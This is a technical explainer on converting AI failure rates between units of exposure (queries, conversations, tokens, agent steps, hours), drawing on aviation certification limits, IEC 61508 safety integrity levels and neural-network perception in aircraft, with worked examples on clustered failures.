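# Choosing units of exposure for AI failure rates: queries, tasks, tokens or hours

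## How engineering states failure rates: per hour and per demand

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Aircraft makers, railways and chemical plants have worked with such rates for decades, and their regulators set upper limits. A fault that could destroy an airliner must not occur more than about once in a billion flight hours. An emergency shutdown system in a plant may have to work at least 99 of every 100 times it is needed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish failure rates, but they mostly divide by the number of prompts a model answered or the number of jobs an agent attempted.

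The same failures give different rates depending on what they are divided by. In 100 hours, a hypothetical chat service answers one million prompts across 200,000 conversations, and 20 of the answers are failures. Its failure rate is 2 in 100,000 prompts, 1 in 10,000 conversations, or one every five hours. A reader who knows only one of these rates cannot tell whether the service meets a limit stated in another unit. Engineers state some rates per hour and others per demand, for reasons that hold only under certain conditions.

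### Terms

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, defines a failure in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or works wrongly. Mistakes by crews, mechanics and developers are classed as errors, which may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. AI testers have no shared definition of failure. One team counts false statements, another harmful answers, and another actions that the user did not authorise, so readers can interpret a published rate only if they know which events the team counted.

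The *unit of exposure* is the unit of use over which an analyst calculates a failure rate, such as a flight hour, a landing or a prompt. A *demand* is one occasion on which a system has to perform its function, such as a fire that should start the sprinklers. A *reliability target* is the highest failure rate or failure probability that a standard or an operator accepts.

Rates and probabilities look alike when they are small, and engineers often let one stand for the other. A rate has a unit and no upper bound; a machine can fail three times an hour. A probability lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to one defined occasion or period. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

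P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is very nearly λt as long as λt is far below 1. With an invented rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten hours of use carry a probability of failure of almost exactly 10⁻⁴. With a rate of 0.2 per hour the shortcut breaks down: λt is 2, which cannot be a probability, and the true value is about 0.86.

An *operational profile* is the mix and frequency of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. A brake that slips on ice has a higher failure rate in Norway than in Spain, even though the brake is the same. Every failure rate assumes an operational profile, even if nobody has written it down.

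AI systems bring units of exposure of their own.

| Unit | What counts as one |
|---|---|
| Query | One prompt to a model together with its response |
| Conversation | A series of queries in which the model sees the earlier ones |
| Token | The piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one unit |
| Agent task | A job with a defined end that an AI system carries out through many actions |
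| Step | One action of an agent within a task, such as a tool call |
| Run | One attempt by an agent at a task |

These units nest. A query contains many tokens, and a conversation contains several queries. A run consists of steps, and a tester may run the same task many times. Hours are more complicated for AI than for aircraft because one model serves many people at once. A *service hour* is an hour of clock time for the whole service, a *conversation-hour* is an hour of one conversation, and an *agent-hour* is an hour of one running agent.

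### Dormant functions and working functions

Safety engineers use both probabilities per demand and rates per hour because safety equipment does two different jobs. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish protective functions, which lie dormant until something goes wrong, from control functions, which must work continuously to keep the situation safe.

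An emergency shutdown function stays dormant while a separate control system runs the plant. It acts only when the control system fails or when something happens that the control system cannot handle, such as a fire. If the shutdown valve seizes, the failure may go unnoticed for months, and it does harm only if a demand arrives while the valve is still stuck. The plant's owner therefore needs to know the probability that the function will be in a failed state when a demand arrives, which is called the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD).

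A function that controls the position of a rail switch is different. Trains pass all day, so a dangerous failure can lead to an accident almost at once, with no quiet period before the next demand. The owner therefore wants to know how often the function fails. The measure is *dangerous failures per hour* (PFH), the average frequency of dangerous failures during operation. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers used to call PFH an average probability per hour, which explains the P.

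Some equipment needs both kinds of measure. A fire pump must start when the alarm sounds and then keep pumping for as long as needed. Lundteigen and Rausand suggest giving its probability of failure on demand (PFD) together with the probability that it keeps running for a specified time.

A PFD for hardware is less of a "per demand" number than its name implies. Suppose a valve fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the failure stays hidden, and a technician tests the valve every τ hours and repairs it if necessary. At time t after a test, the probability that the valve has failed is about λt. It climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, and its average over the interval is

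PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With an invented failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.009, and testing twice a year halves it. This PFD is the share of time that the valve is broken without anyone knowing. It is calculated from an hourly rate and a maintenance schedule, without counting demands. A language model can fail on a query without anything having been broken beforehand, because the failure arises from the way the model processes that particular prompt. Its failure rate per query therefore doesn't depend on a schedule of inspection and repair.

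### Aviation and the flight hour

Civil aviation states most of its targets per hour. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule for the systems of large airplanes, the more harm a failure condition would do, the less often it may occur. The FAA gives a range of rates for each grade of harm.

| Grade | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect permitted at this grade | Meaning over the life of the fleet |
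|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 10⁻³ or less, above 10⁻⁵ | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | One or more times in the life of each airplane |
| Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less, above 10⁻⁷ | Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | Unlikely for any one airplane, several times across a number of them |
| Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less, above 10⁻⁹ | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | A few times across all airplanes of the type |
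| Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Not expected on any airplane of the type |

These limits are all orders of magnitude, so a calculated value may exceed its limit by a factor of two for a remote condition and by a factor of three for the two rarer grades. Even when the value is low enough, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and the FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

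"Average probability per flight hour" is the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur during the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, analysts take the probability of the condition on a typical flight of mean duration and divide it by that duration.

The analyst begins by describing an average flight: how long it lasts (total hours divided by number of flights) and how much of it goes to takeoff, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing. Next comes the probability that the failure condition arises on such a flight. A component may fail more readily in one phase than in another, so the calculation uses its *hazard*, the rate at which failure occurs at a given point, provided it has not occurred before. Writing H₁, H₂ and so on for the hazard added up over each phase, the probability for a component in working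 order at the start is

P = 1 − e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂) × … × e^(−Hₙ)

A third step averages this probability over the relevant sequence of flights, because a hidden failure can persist from one flight to the next. The last step divides the average by the mean flight duration in hours.

The failure rate per flight hour depends on flight length even when every component fails at a constant hourly rate. Suppose a system has two redundant components, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and each checked before every departure, and only the loss of both is catastrophic. On a 2.5-hour flight, each fails with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so both fail with probability 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. On a ten-hour flight, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This rate is four times higher because a longer flight leaves more time for the second component to fail after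 the first. The FAA also warns that a slow fluid leak may be harmless on a flight of mean duration but critical on a longer one, in which case the analyst must use a better model than the mean flight.

For hidden failures, this hourly scheme also sets a limit on a probability that is not per hour. When a hidden failure and one further failure would together cause a catastrophe, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. This probability is the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can persist. In a worked example from the FAA, a part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so it may already have failed with probability 4 × 10⁻³. The other part fails on a 2.5-hour flight with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ for the flight, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure exceeds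 the 1 in 1,000 limit. Like a PFD, this limit concerns whether the backup is working when the other part fails.

Aviation states some probabilities per flight and others per flight hour. In its tables of accepted probabilities, the FAA gives strong headwinds, rejected takeoffs and go-arounds per flight only, and severe gusts per flight hour only. For several other events it gives both figures, and dividing the per-flight figure by the hourly one gives an implied flight length. This is about 1.7 hours for a fire in a lavatory (2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour), nearly seven hours for exceeding the maximum operating speed, and about 36 minutes for needing to jettison fuel. Rounding and differences between the fleets behind the data probably account for the spread, but no single constant would convert the whole table from flights to hours. *AWB-150A*, a bulletin from the US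 Air Force's Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, defines the probability of a mishap over either a single flying hour or a single sortie.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by dividing an accident rate twice. According to the FAA, the British civil aviation authority did this in the 1960s, when it had to certify Concorde. It put the probability of a severe accident from any cause at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that hazards in the airplane's systems accounted for roughly 10 percent of these accidents, which left an allowance of one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together.

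That allowance was hard to apply because checking whether an airplane met it required analysing every system and adding up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave each 10⁻⁹. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European advisory text, contains the same reasoning and states that the figure of about 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since.

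Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different figure, a 1970s accident rate of roughly four per million hours. Ten percent of that is four per ten million hours, and because new designs were supposed to improve on the record, regulators chose one per ten million. His account then also divides by 100, the assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions. The two histories begin a factor of four apart and arrive at the same limit, which suggests that the exact starting rate never mattered much. The limit is each condition's share of a total allowance. If an airplane had 300 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100 (an invented number), each could be exactly at 10⁻⁹ while the total came to three times the original allowance. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and defends them by arguing that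 the safety achieved in service, together with fail-safe design, has stayed acceptable.

Vincent notes that accident statistics also exist per flight and per departure, but he prefers hours because time at risk relates best to people's lives. *Normalized Average Probability*, an anonymous essay on the personal site MathPages, justifies hours differently. It treats deaths per passenger-mile as the fundamental measure of transport risk, and hours in the air as a fair substitute for miles because large airliners all cruise at about the same speed. The two justifications agree for a risk that runs through the whole flight, but they may not agree for a risk that arises once per flight.

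### A function used only at landing

Some functions are needed only during landing, but their failure would be catastrophic. The limit for such a failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, although the airplane uses the function once per flight. If the analyst divides the probability of failure per landing by the mean flight length, the permitted probability per landing is 10⁻⁹ multiplied by that length in hours. This is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for two-hour flights and 10⁻⁸ for ten-hour flights, so the permitted probability of failure per landing is five times as high for the long-haul airplane.

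The current US circular prevents this result. When a failure condition matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA applies the requirement per flight and tells the analyst to divide by one hour, however long the flight is. It does this so that the condition meets the criterion in the phase where it matters, without hours of cruise diluting the risk.

| Mean flight length | Limit per landing, dividing by mean flight length | Limit per landing, dividing by one hour |
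|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

The same anonymous writer criticizes the rule in MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, and reports that the rule puts the United States at odds with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which divides by mean flight length throughout. The writer objects that the division was meant to make airplanes with different flight lengths comparable, so that one threshold can apply to them all, and never to turn a probability into a rate.

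A worked example from MathPages compares two systems. One has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other has a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the first 30 minutes of each flight and none afterwards. On ten-hour flights, both have a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, which exactly meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. On two-hour flights, the first system still meets the limit, but the second exceeds it at 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because the airplane takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. Dividing by mean flight length therefore accounts for the extra takeoffs. Under the one-hour rule, the second system would have a rate of 10⁻⁸ and exceed the limit on both airplanes.

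The dispute is about whether the limit should hold risk constant per flight hour or per landing. Over ten million flight hours, an airplane type on two-hour flights makes five million landings, and a type on ten-hour flights makes one million. Dividing by flight length allows each type 0.01 expected catastrophes from the landing function over those hours. Dividing by one hour allows 0.005 on the short flights and 0.001 on the long ones, so the allowed risk is the same at every landing. An operator who thinks in passenger-miles has reason to prefer dividing by flight length, while a passenger about to land has reason to prefer dividing by one hour. Neither can work out the required reliability of a landing system from the figure 10⁻⁹ per flight hour without knowing which divisor the regulator uses.

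### IEC 61508: two tables for one scale

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or a version for their own sector. The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, uses IEC 61511. Both standards grade a safety function by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 for the least demanding to 4 for the most. Each level corresponds to a range of PFD and a range of PFH. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the two sets of ranges side by side.

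| Level | PFD (probability per demand) | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The column to use depends on how often the function has to act. In *low-demand mode* it acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year. In *high-demand mode* it also acts only on demand, but demands come more often. In *continuous mode* it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. PFD is the measure for low-demand mode and PFH for continuous mode.

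The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 at every level, and a short calculation shows where they meet. In low-demand use, an accident requires a demand and a function that has failed when the demand comes. If the function is the only protection, the frequency of hazardous events is therefore

hazardous event frequency ≈ demand rate × PFD

With one demand every 10,000 hours, a PFD of 10⁻² produces 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour. These two values are the upper limits of SIL 2 in their respective columns, and the limits of the other three levels match in the same way. The official boundary between the modes is one demand per year, or every 8,760 hours, which is close to this rate.

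Away from the crossing point, the same level corresponds to different rates of hazardous events. For example, if a function has a PFD of 0.01, the limit for SIL 2, and demands come once in 100,000 hours, hazardous events occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times less often than the hourly limit for SIL 2. If demands come every 1,000 hours, the formula gives 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1. Estimating how often people will come to harm therefore requires a separate figure for the demand rate as well as the PFD.

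The formula also has a limit when demands are frequent, because the next demand soon exposes any failure. If staff then repair the function, each failure leaves at most one demand unmet, so hazardous events cannot outnumber failures. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore treat PFH as an upper bound on the frequency of hazardous events in high-demand mode. For a single component with PFD = λτ/2, the product of demand rate and PFD reaches λ when there are two demands in each test interval. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 had a second criterion at this point, under which a function also counted as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests, the scheduled tests that reveal hidden failures. Later practice uses only the yearly boundary. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students to question "once per year", and add that the low-demand measure remains usable in part of the high-demand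 range.

Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode may consist of a single chain of components, but in high-demand or continuous mode it must keep working after one hardware fault, which in practice requires redundant equipment.

The mode of operation does not always determine the measure. IEC 61508 assigns PFH to both high-demand and continuous mode, but under IEC 61511 engineers may use either PFD or PFH in high-demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 contains no guidance on how to choose.

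In their case study, gas collects in a drum, and if the pressure gets too high, a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve must open the outlet to a flare. A mechanical safety element backs up this instrumented function and opens at a slightly higher pressure. The owner tolerates one accident in 10,000 years. The required PFD of the instrumented function is 0.005 at two demands a year, 0.002 at five and 0.001 at ten, all of which are SIL 2. At twenty demands a year it drops to 0.0005, and the function has to meet SIL 3. The required PFH stays the same in all four cases because the hourly measure does not include the demand rate.

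The published figures imply that the mechanical element fails on 1 occasion in 100, so the instrumented function can be allowed to fail about once in 100 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is a SIL 1 requirement. The same tolerable accident frequency therefore leads to SIL 1 when failures are counted per hour and to SIL 2 or 3 when they are counted per demand.

The hourly measure is the stricter one in the whitepaper's example. Its hypothetical failure rates for the sensor, logic unit and valve add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost four times the permitted PFH. The same hardware passes by PFD if there are two demands a year and technicians test it every 2,439 hours. The results differ because more frequent testing and repair lower the PFD but not the PFH of a single chain of components. At 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the function fails about 0.036 times a year, but tests catch most of these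 failures before a demand arrives, and only about 0.01 a year coincide with one.

The credit has limits. If the owner tolerates only a tenth as many accidents and there are twenty demands a year, the PFD formula requires a proof test every 24 hours. Lundteigen and colleagues say testing this often is unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment. They recommend that industry agree on a way to count successful responses to real demands as tests.

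### Software without a failure probability

The rates in these calculations are for physical parts that break. The FAA wants analysts to use the steady failure rate of mature components, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and to draw on service history where it exists. Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. How often that happens depends on the operational profile. Redundancy greatly reduces the risk from hardware failures, but it helps little if two computers run the same faulty program.

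Exhaustive testing would find the mistakes in a simple device. For complex systems, the FAA considers it impossible when nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, and impractical when it would take too many tests. The agency instead accepts *development assurance*, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous those activities must be. For software, the FAA refers applicants to DO-178, an industry document now in revision C. DO-178C assigns software a level according to the harm its failure could cause, and each level has its own objectives for planning, review and testing. A level does not specify a failure rate, and a safety analyst may not derive one from it for use in the calculation.

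MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, takes a similar approach. For hardware, it combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, it replaces the probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard, because past data cannot be used to estimate the failure probability of a software function as they can for a mechanical part. In civil aviation, the FAA likewise does not consider it feasible to quantify the errors of crews and mechanics.

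The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore covers only what the FAA calls statistically controllable contributors. Development assurance addresses design mistakes, including those in software. When a language model gives a wrong answer while all its hardware works as intended, the failure belongs with the software mistakes. Testers can estimate the rate of such failures by submitting thousands of queries and counting the wrong answers, but the estimate holds only for the operational profile of their test.

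## The arithmetic of converting one unit into another

To compare a chat model's failure rate per query with a limit per hour, we need the number of queries in an hour, which is easy to find. For some purposes we also need an assumption about whether failures depend on one another, and a wrong assumption can change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

### Average counts and probabilities

If each use of a system fails with probability p and there are r uses per hour, then

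failures per hour = r × p

The result is the average number of failures. It is correct whether failures occur one at a time or in bursts, because averages can be added even when the events are related. If some uses are riskier than others, p is the average risk over all uses.

The failure probability per query and the number of queries per hour must come from the same operational profile, and an analyst can break this rule without noticing. Suppose, in an invented example, that people spend half their conversation time on small talk, at 60 queries an hour with no failures, and half on technical work, at 20 queries an hour with a failure probability of 0.001 per query. The average is then 40 queries and 0.01 failures per hour. A tester who samples equal numbers of queries from the two kinds of conversation measures a failure probability of 0.0005, multiplies it by 40 and gets 0.02 failures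 per hour, twice the true rate. The estimate is too high because technical work makes up half of the tester's sample but only a quarter of actual queries, even though it takes up half of the hours.

An operator may instead want to know how likely it is that a conversation, a flight or a year will include any failure at all. If n uses each fail with probability p, independently of one another, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

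P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, this is very nearly np. For ten uses, this approximation is good enough for most purposes if p is 0.01 or less.

| p | Shortcut, 10 × p | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00996 |

Statisticians call this the Bernoulli model. It assumes that each use either succeeds or fails, that every use has the same probability of failure, and that outcomes are independent. The Poisson model is the equivalent for continuous time. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate, that no two occur at the same instant, and that the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent. It leads to the formula 1 − e^(−λt) that engineers use for hardware. For rare failures the two models give nearly the same result, because (1 − p)ⁿ is then almost exactly e^(−np).

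Conversations with a language model can violate these assumptions. An answer may be partly wrong, and some topics are harder than others. The model's earlier answers are also part of its input, so a mistake in the third response may recur in the fourth. If difficulty varies at random from one query to the next, the formula still holds with the average p in place of a constant one. Differences in difficulty matter when whole conversations are easy or hard, because further failures are then more likely in a conversation that already has one.

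### A conversation of ten queries

In an invented example used for all the conversions, a conversation has 10 queries, the model writes 400 tokens in response to each, and the conversation lasts 15 minutes. One conversation-hour therefore contains 4 conversations, 40 queries and 16,000 output tokens. Dividing an hourly target by one of these counts gives the target per conversation, query or output token. The table does this for 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1 in continuous mode, and for 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

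| Unit | Uses per conversation-hour | Target of 10⁻⁵ per conversation-hour | Target of 10⁻⁹ per conversation-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Query | 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Output token | 16,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The looser target allows one failure in 4 million queries, and the stricter target allows one in 40 billion. The entries for conversations assume that a conversation contains at most one failure, or that the analyst counts every failure in it.

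The token row needs more care than the others. A false answer is usually false as a whole, not at one particular token, so for answers of 400 tokens the rate per token is the rate per query divided by 400. If the model starts to write 800 tokens per answer and gets just as many answers wrong, its failure rate per token halves, although users are no better off. If instead each token has an independent chance of being wrong, the rate per token stays the same and the longer answers fail about twice as often. An analyst needs to know which description is closer to the truth before applying a rate per token to answers of a different length.

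Real conversations also differ in length, which matters when failures are common. Suppose one query in ten fails, and half of all conversations have 1 query while the other half have 19. The mean is 10 queries, and the formula for ten queries gives a 65 percent chance that a conversation contains a failure, but the true figure is 48 percent. When failures are rare, the variation hardly matters, because the expected number of failures depends only on the mean length.

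### Failures that fall together

Suppose that users send 1,000 queries in 100 conversations of equal length, and that 10 queries fail, a failure rate of 1 percent per query. The share of conversations containing a failure is 1 percent if all ten failures occur in the same conversation and 10 percent if each occurs in a different one. If queries failed independently, the share would average 9.6 percent. The failure rate per query is the same in each case, so calculating the share of failed conversations also requires knowing how the failures are distributed across conversations.

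This range is general. For n uses that each fail with probability p,

p ≤ P(at least one failure in n uses) ≤ np

Both bounds hold whether or not the queries fail independently. The lower bound is p because a conversation fails whenever its first query does. The upper bound is np, or 1 if np is greater than 1, because adding up the n probabilities counts a conversation with several failures more than once, so the sum is never too low.

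Moderate clustering is enough to bring the result close to the lower end. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are on a subject where the model gets half of its answers wrong, and it makes no mistakes elsewhere. Overall, 1 percent of queries fail. Nearly every conversation on the difficult subject contains a failure, so about 2 percent of all conversations do, roughly a fifth of the 9.6 percent that the independence formula predicts. The share can exceed 9.6 percent only if one failure makes another in the same conversation less likely, perhaps because the model makes fewer errors after the user corrects it.

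Ignoring clustering is safe when using a query failure rate to cap the conversation failure rate, but not the reverse. If each conversation has ten queries, an operator with a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per conversation can require 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per query. The service will then meet the conversation target however the failures are clustered, and the requirement is at most ten times stricter than necessary. But if a tester reports that 1 percent of conversations contained a failure, the rate per query may be anything from 0.1 to 1 percent, and dividing by ten gives the lowest value in that range.

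The choice of which of the two rates to limit depends on how failures cause harm. If a nurse asks for ten patients' doses in one conversation, each wrong answer endangers another patient, so the number of failed queries matters. If a model reveals a password, revealing it again does little further damage, so the share of conversations with at least one failure is the better measure.

Clustered queries also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. With ten queries per conversation, 1,000 queries carry about as much information as 308 independent ones if the correlation is 0.25, and the same amount as 100 if it is 1.

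Some systems fail only when several uses go wrong together. A collision-warning system, for instance, may lose sight of another aircraft only after missing it in several camera images. If k uses must all fail, independence gives a probability of pᵏ, but if they always fail together the probability is p. With p = 0.001 and k = 3, that is the difference between one in a billion and one in a thousand. When a failure requires at least k errors among n uses, the only bound that holds without further assumptions is

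P(at least k errors in n uses) ≤ np / k

since there are np errors on average and every such failure uses up k of them. Independence is therefore close to the worst case where one error is enough to cause a failure, and can be wildly optimistic where several are needed.

### Whose hour

An hourly target is incomplete unless it specifies whether it means conversation-hours or service hours. A chat service with a million simultaneous conversations accumulates a million conversation-hours in every service hour. A rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per conversation-hour then means one failure in about six weeks (1,000 service hours), while a rate of 10⁻⁵ means ten failures every service hour. If a regulator wrote "10⁻⁹ per hour" and meant service hours, each query could fail with a probability of no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, assuming 40 queries per conversation-hour.

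Aviation measures failure rates per hour of a single airplane's operation, so a larger fleet may have more failures at the same rate. The closest equivalent for a chat service is the conversation-hour, but the comparison is loose because an hour of an airliner's operation exposes everyone on board, while a conversation usually has one user.

A person deciding whether to ask a model for medical advice needs to know the risk in that conversation, regardless of how many other people use the service. But a single failure can also harm people outside the conversation, for example if the model helps someone build a weapon. The public bears the risk of such failures from every conversation at once, so the rate per service hour or service year describes its situation better.

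Failures with a common cause complicate the conversion from conversations to the whole service. A faulty update could make all one million conversations fail together. If this happened once in a billion service hours and nothing else went wrong, the rate per conversation-hour would still be 10⁻⁹ and the average would still be 0.001 failures per service hour. But the public would see one disaster with a million failures instead of a million separate incidents, one every six weeks. The bounds for clustering apply here too, so the probability that a given service hour contains any failure lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³.

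Hourly rates also depend on speed. Suppose a new model is faster and users finish the same ten queries in 5 minutes, so that an hour of conversation contains 120 queries. If the failure probability per query stays the same, so does the risk in each conversation, but the rate per conversation-hour triples. To stay within 10⁻⁵ per conversation-hour, the faster model would have to fail on at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ of queries.

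Agents can be much faster, since nobody has to read and type between their actions. A hypothetical agent that takes a step every two seconds takes 1,800 steps an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per agent-hour allows only 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ failures per step. A customer who wants one job done may find this unreasonable, because a slower agent would be allowed more failures per step, even though two agents with the same failure rate per step expose the job to the same risk. The hourly rate is more useful to someone supervising the agent for an hour, because it shows how many failures to expect in that time.

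Idle time has the reverse effect. A user who leaves a conversation open all day and sends ten queries over eight hours makes 1.25 queries per conversation-hour. The target of 10⁻⁵ per conversation-hour then permits a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per query, 32 times as high as in the 15-minute conversation. Anyone who sets a target per conversation-hour therefore has to decide whether to count idle time.

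### Camera frames and flight hours

Aircraft makers face these problems when they want to use neural networks to find the runway or other traffic in camera images. The networks process several images a second, and successive images look almost alike, but safety limits are usually set per flight hour.

The conversion between units is easy to overlook. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles, and argues that an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car whose acceptable rate is once in 10⁹ images. At an assumed ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so one failure in 10⁹ images is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That is 3,600 times the hourly limit if every misclassified image makes the car fail, which depends on the rest of the system.

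The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this question in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Their example was a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) deliberately limits the network to single images and leaves everything that depends on time to conventional software. That software links detections from successive images into a track for each aircraft and can fill a gap by extrapolating from earlier detections. This division is partly meant to keep error rates from accumulating over time. Elsewhere, the report loosely describes a small error rate as "exponentially increasing over time". The expected number of errors actually grows in proportion to time, while the probability of an error-free flight shrinks exponentially.

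Tracking software has requirements of its own. The errors it receives should average zero, have a known spread and be uncorrelated from one frame to the next. Cima and colleagues consider two possibilities for a network that has just made a large error:

- The error may come from an isolated quirk, where changing a single pixel would be enough to put the output right. The next image differs slightly, so another large error is no more likely than usual.
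- The aircraft may be in conditions that are intrinsically hard or that the training data covered poorly. The next image comes from the same conditions, so another large error is more likely, and the tracker receives a whole sequence of them.

The usual guarantee for a trained network limits the average error over images drawn independently from all permitted operating conditions, so it does not distinguish between these cases. A flight, however, stays in one set of conditions for minutes at a time. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to calculate average errors separately for subsets of the operating conditions, so that a good overall average cannot hide high errors in one subset. The public version of their report omits, for confidentiality, the detailed analysis of how tracking and the network work together, so it contains no worked conversion from errors per frame to a system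 failure rate.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the Italian manufacturer Leonardo, converts an error rate per output into a failure rate per flight hour. The network it studies helps a helicopter line up with a runway. Dalla Corte takes p to be the share of test inputs on which the network's error exceeds a safety threshold, and multiplies outputs per second by 3,600 to get N, the number of outputs in a flight hour. The rest of the calculation depends on how many excessive errors it takes to cause a failure. The results below use an invented network with ten outputs a second and p = 0.001.

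| What causes a failure | Dalla Corte's formula | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A single excessive error | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Almost 1 |
| k = 5 excessive errors in a row | (N / k) × pᵏ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| At least 5 excessive errors within 10 outputs | N × the binomial probability for one window | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The formula for errors in a row divides the hour into separate blocks of k outputs, but a run of errors can begin at any output, so the probability is closer to N × pᵏ, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Even with this correction, the same network fails constantly under one definition of failure and comfortably meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ under another.

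The favorable results depend on the assumption that errors are independent from one frame to the next. To see how much this matters, let q be the probability that an excessive error is followed by another on the next frame. Runs of errors then start N × p × (1 − q) times an hour, and each run has probability q⁴ of reaching five frames. The hypothetical network makes 36 errors an hour in every row of the next table.

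| q | Runs of any length, per hour | Runs of five or more, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent errors) | 36 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

A one-in-ten chance of repetition raises the rate of five-frame failures by a factor of about 90 million, while the number of separate runs falls slightly, as expected from the bounds for clustering. A test on single images in random order measures p but not q, so q has to be measured on continuous sequences recorded in realistic conditions.

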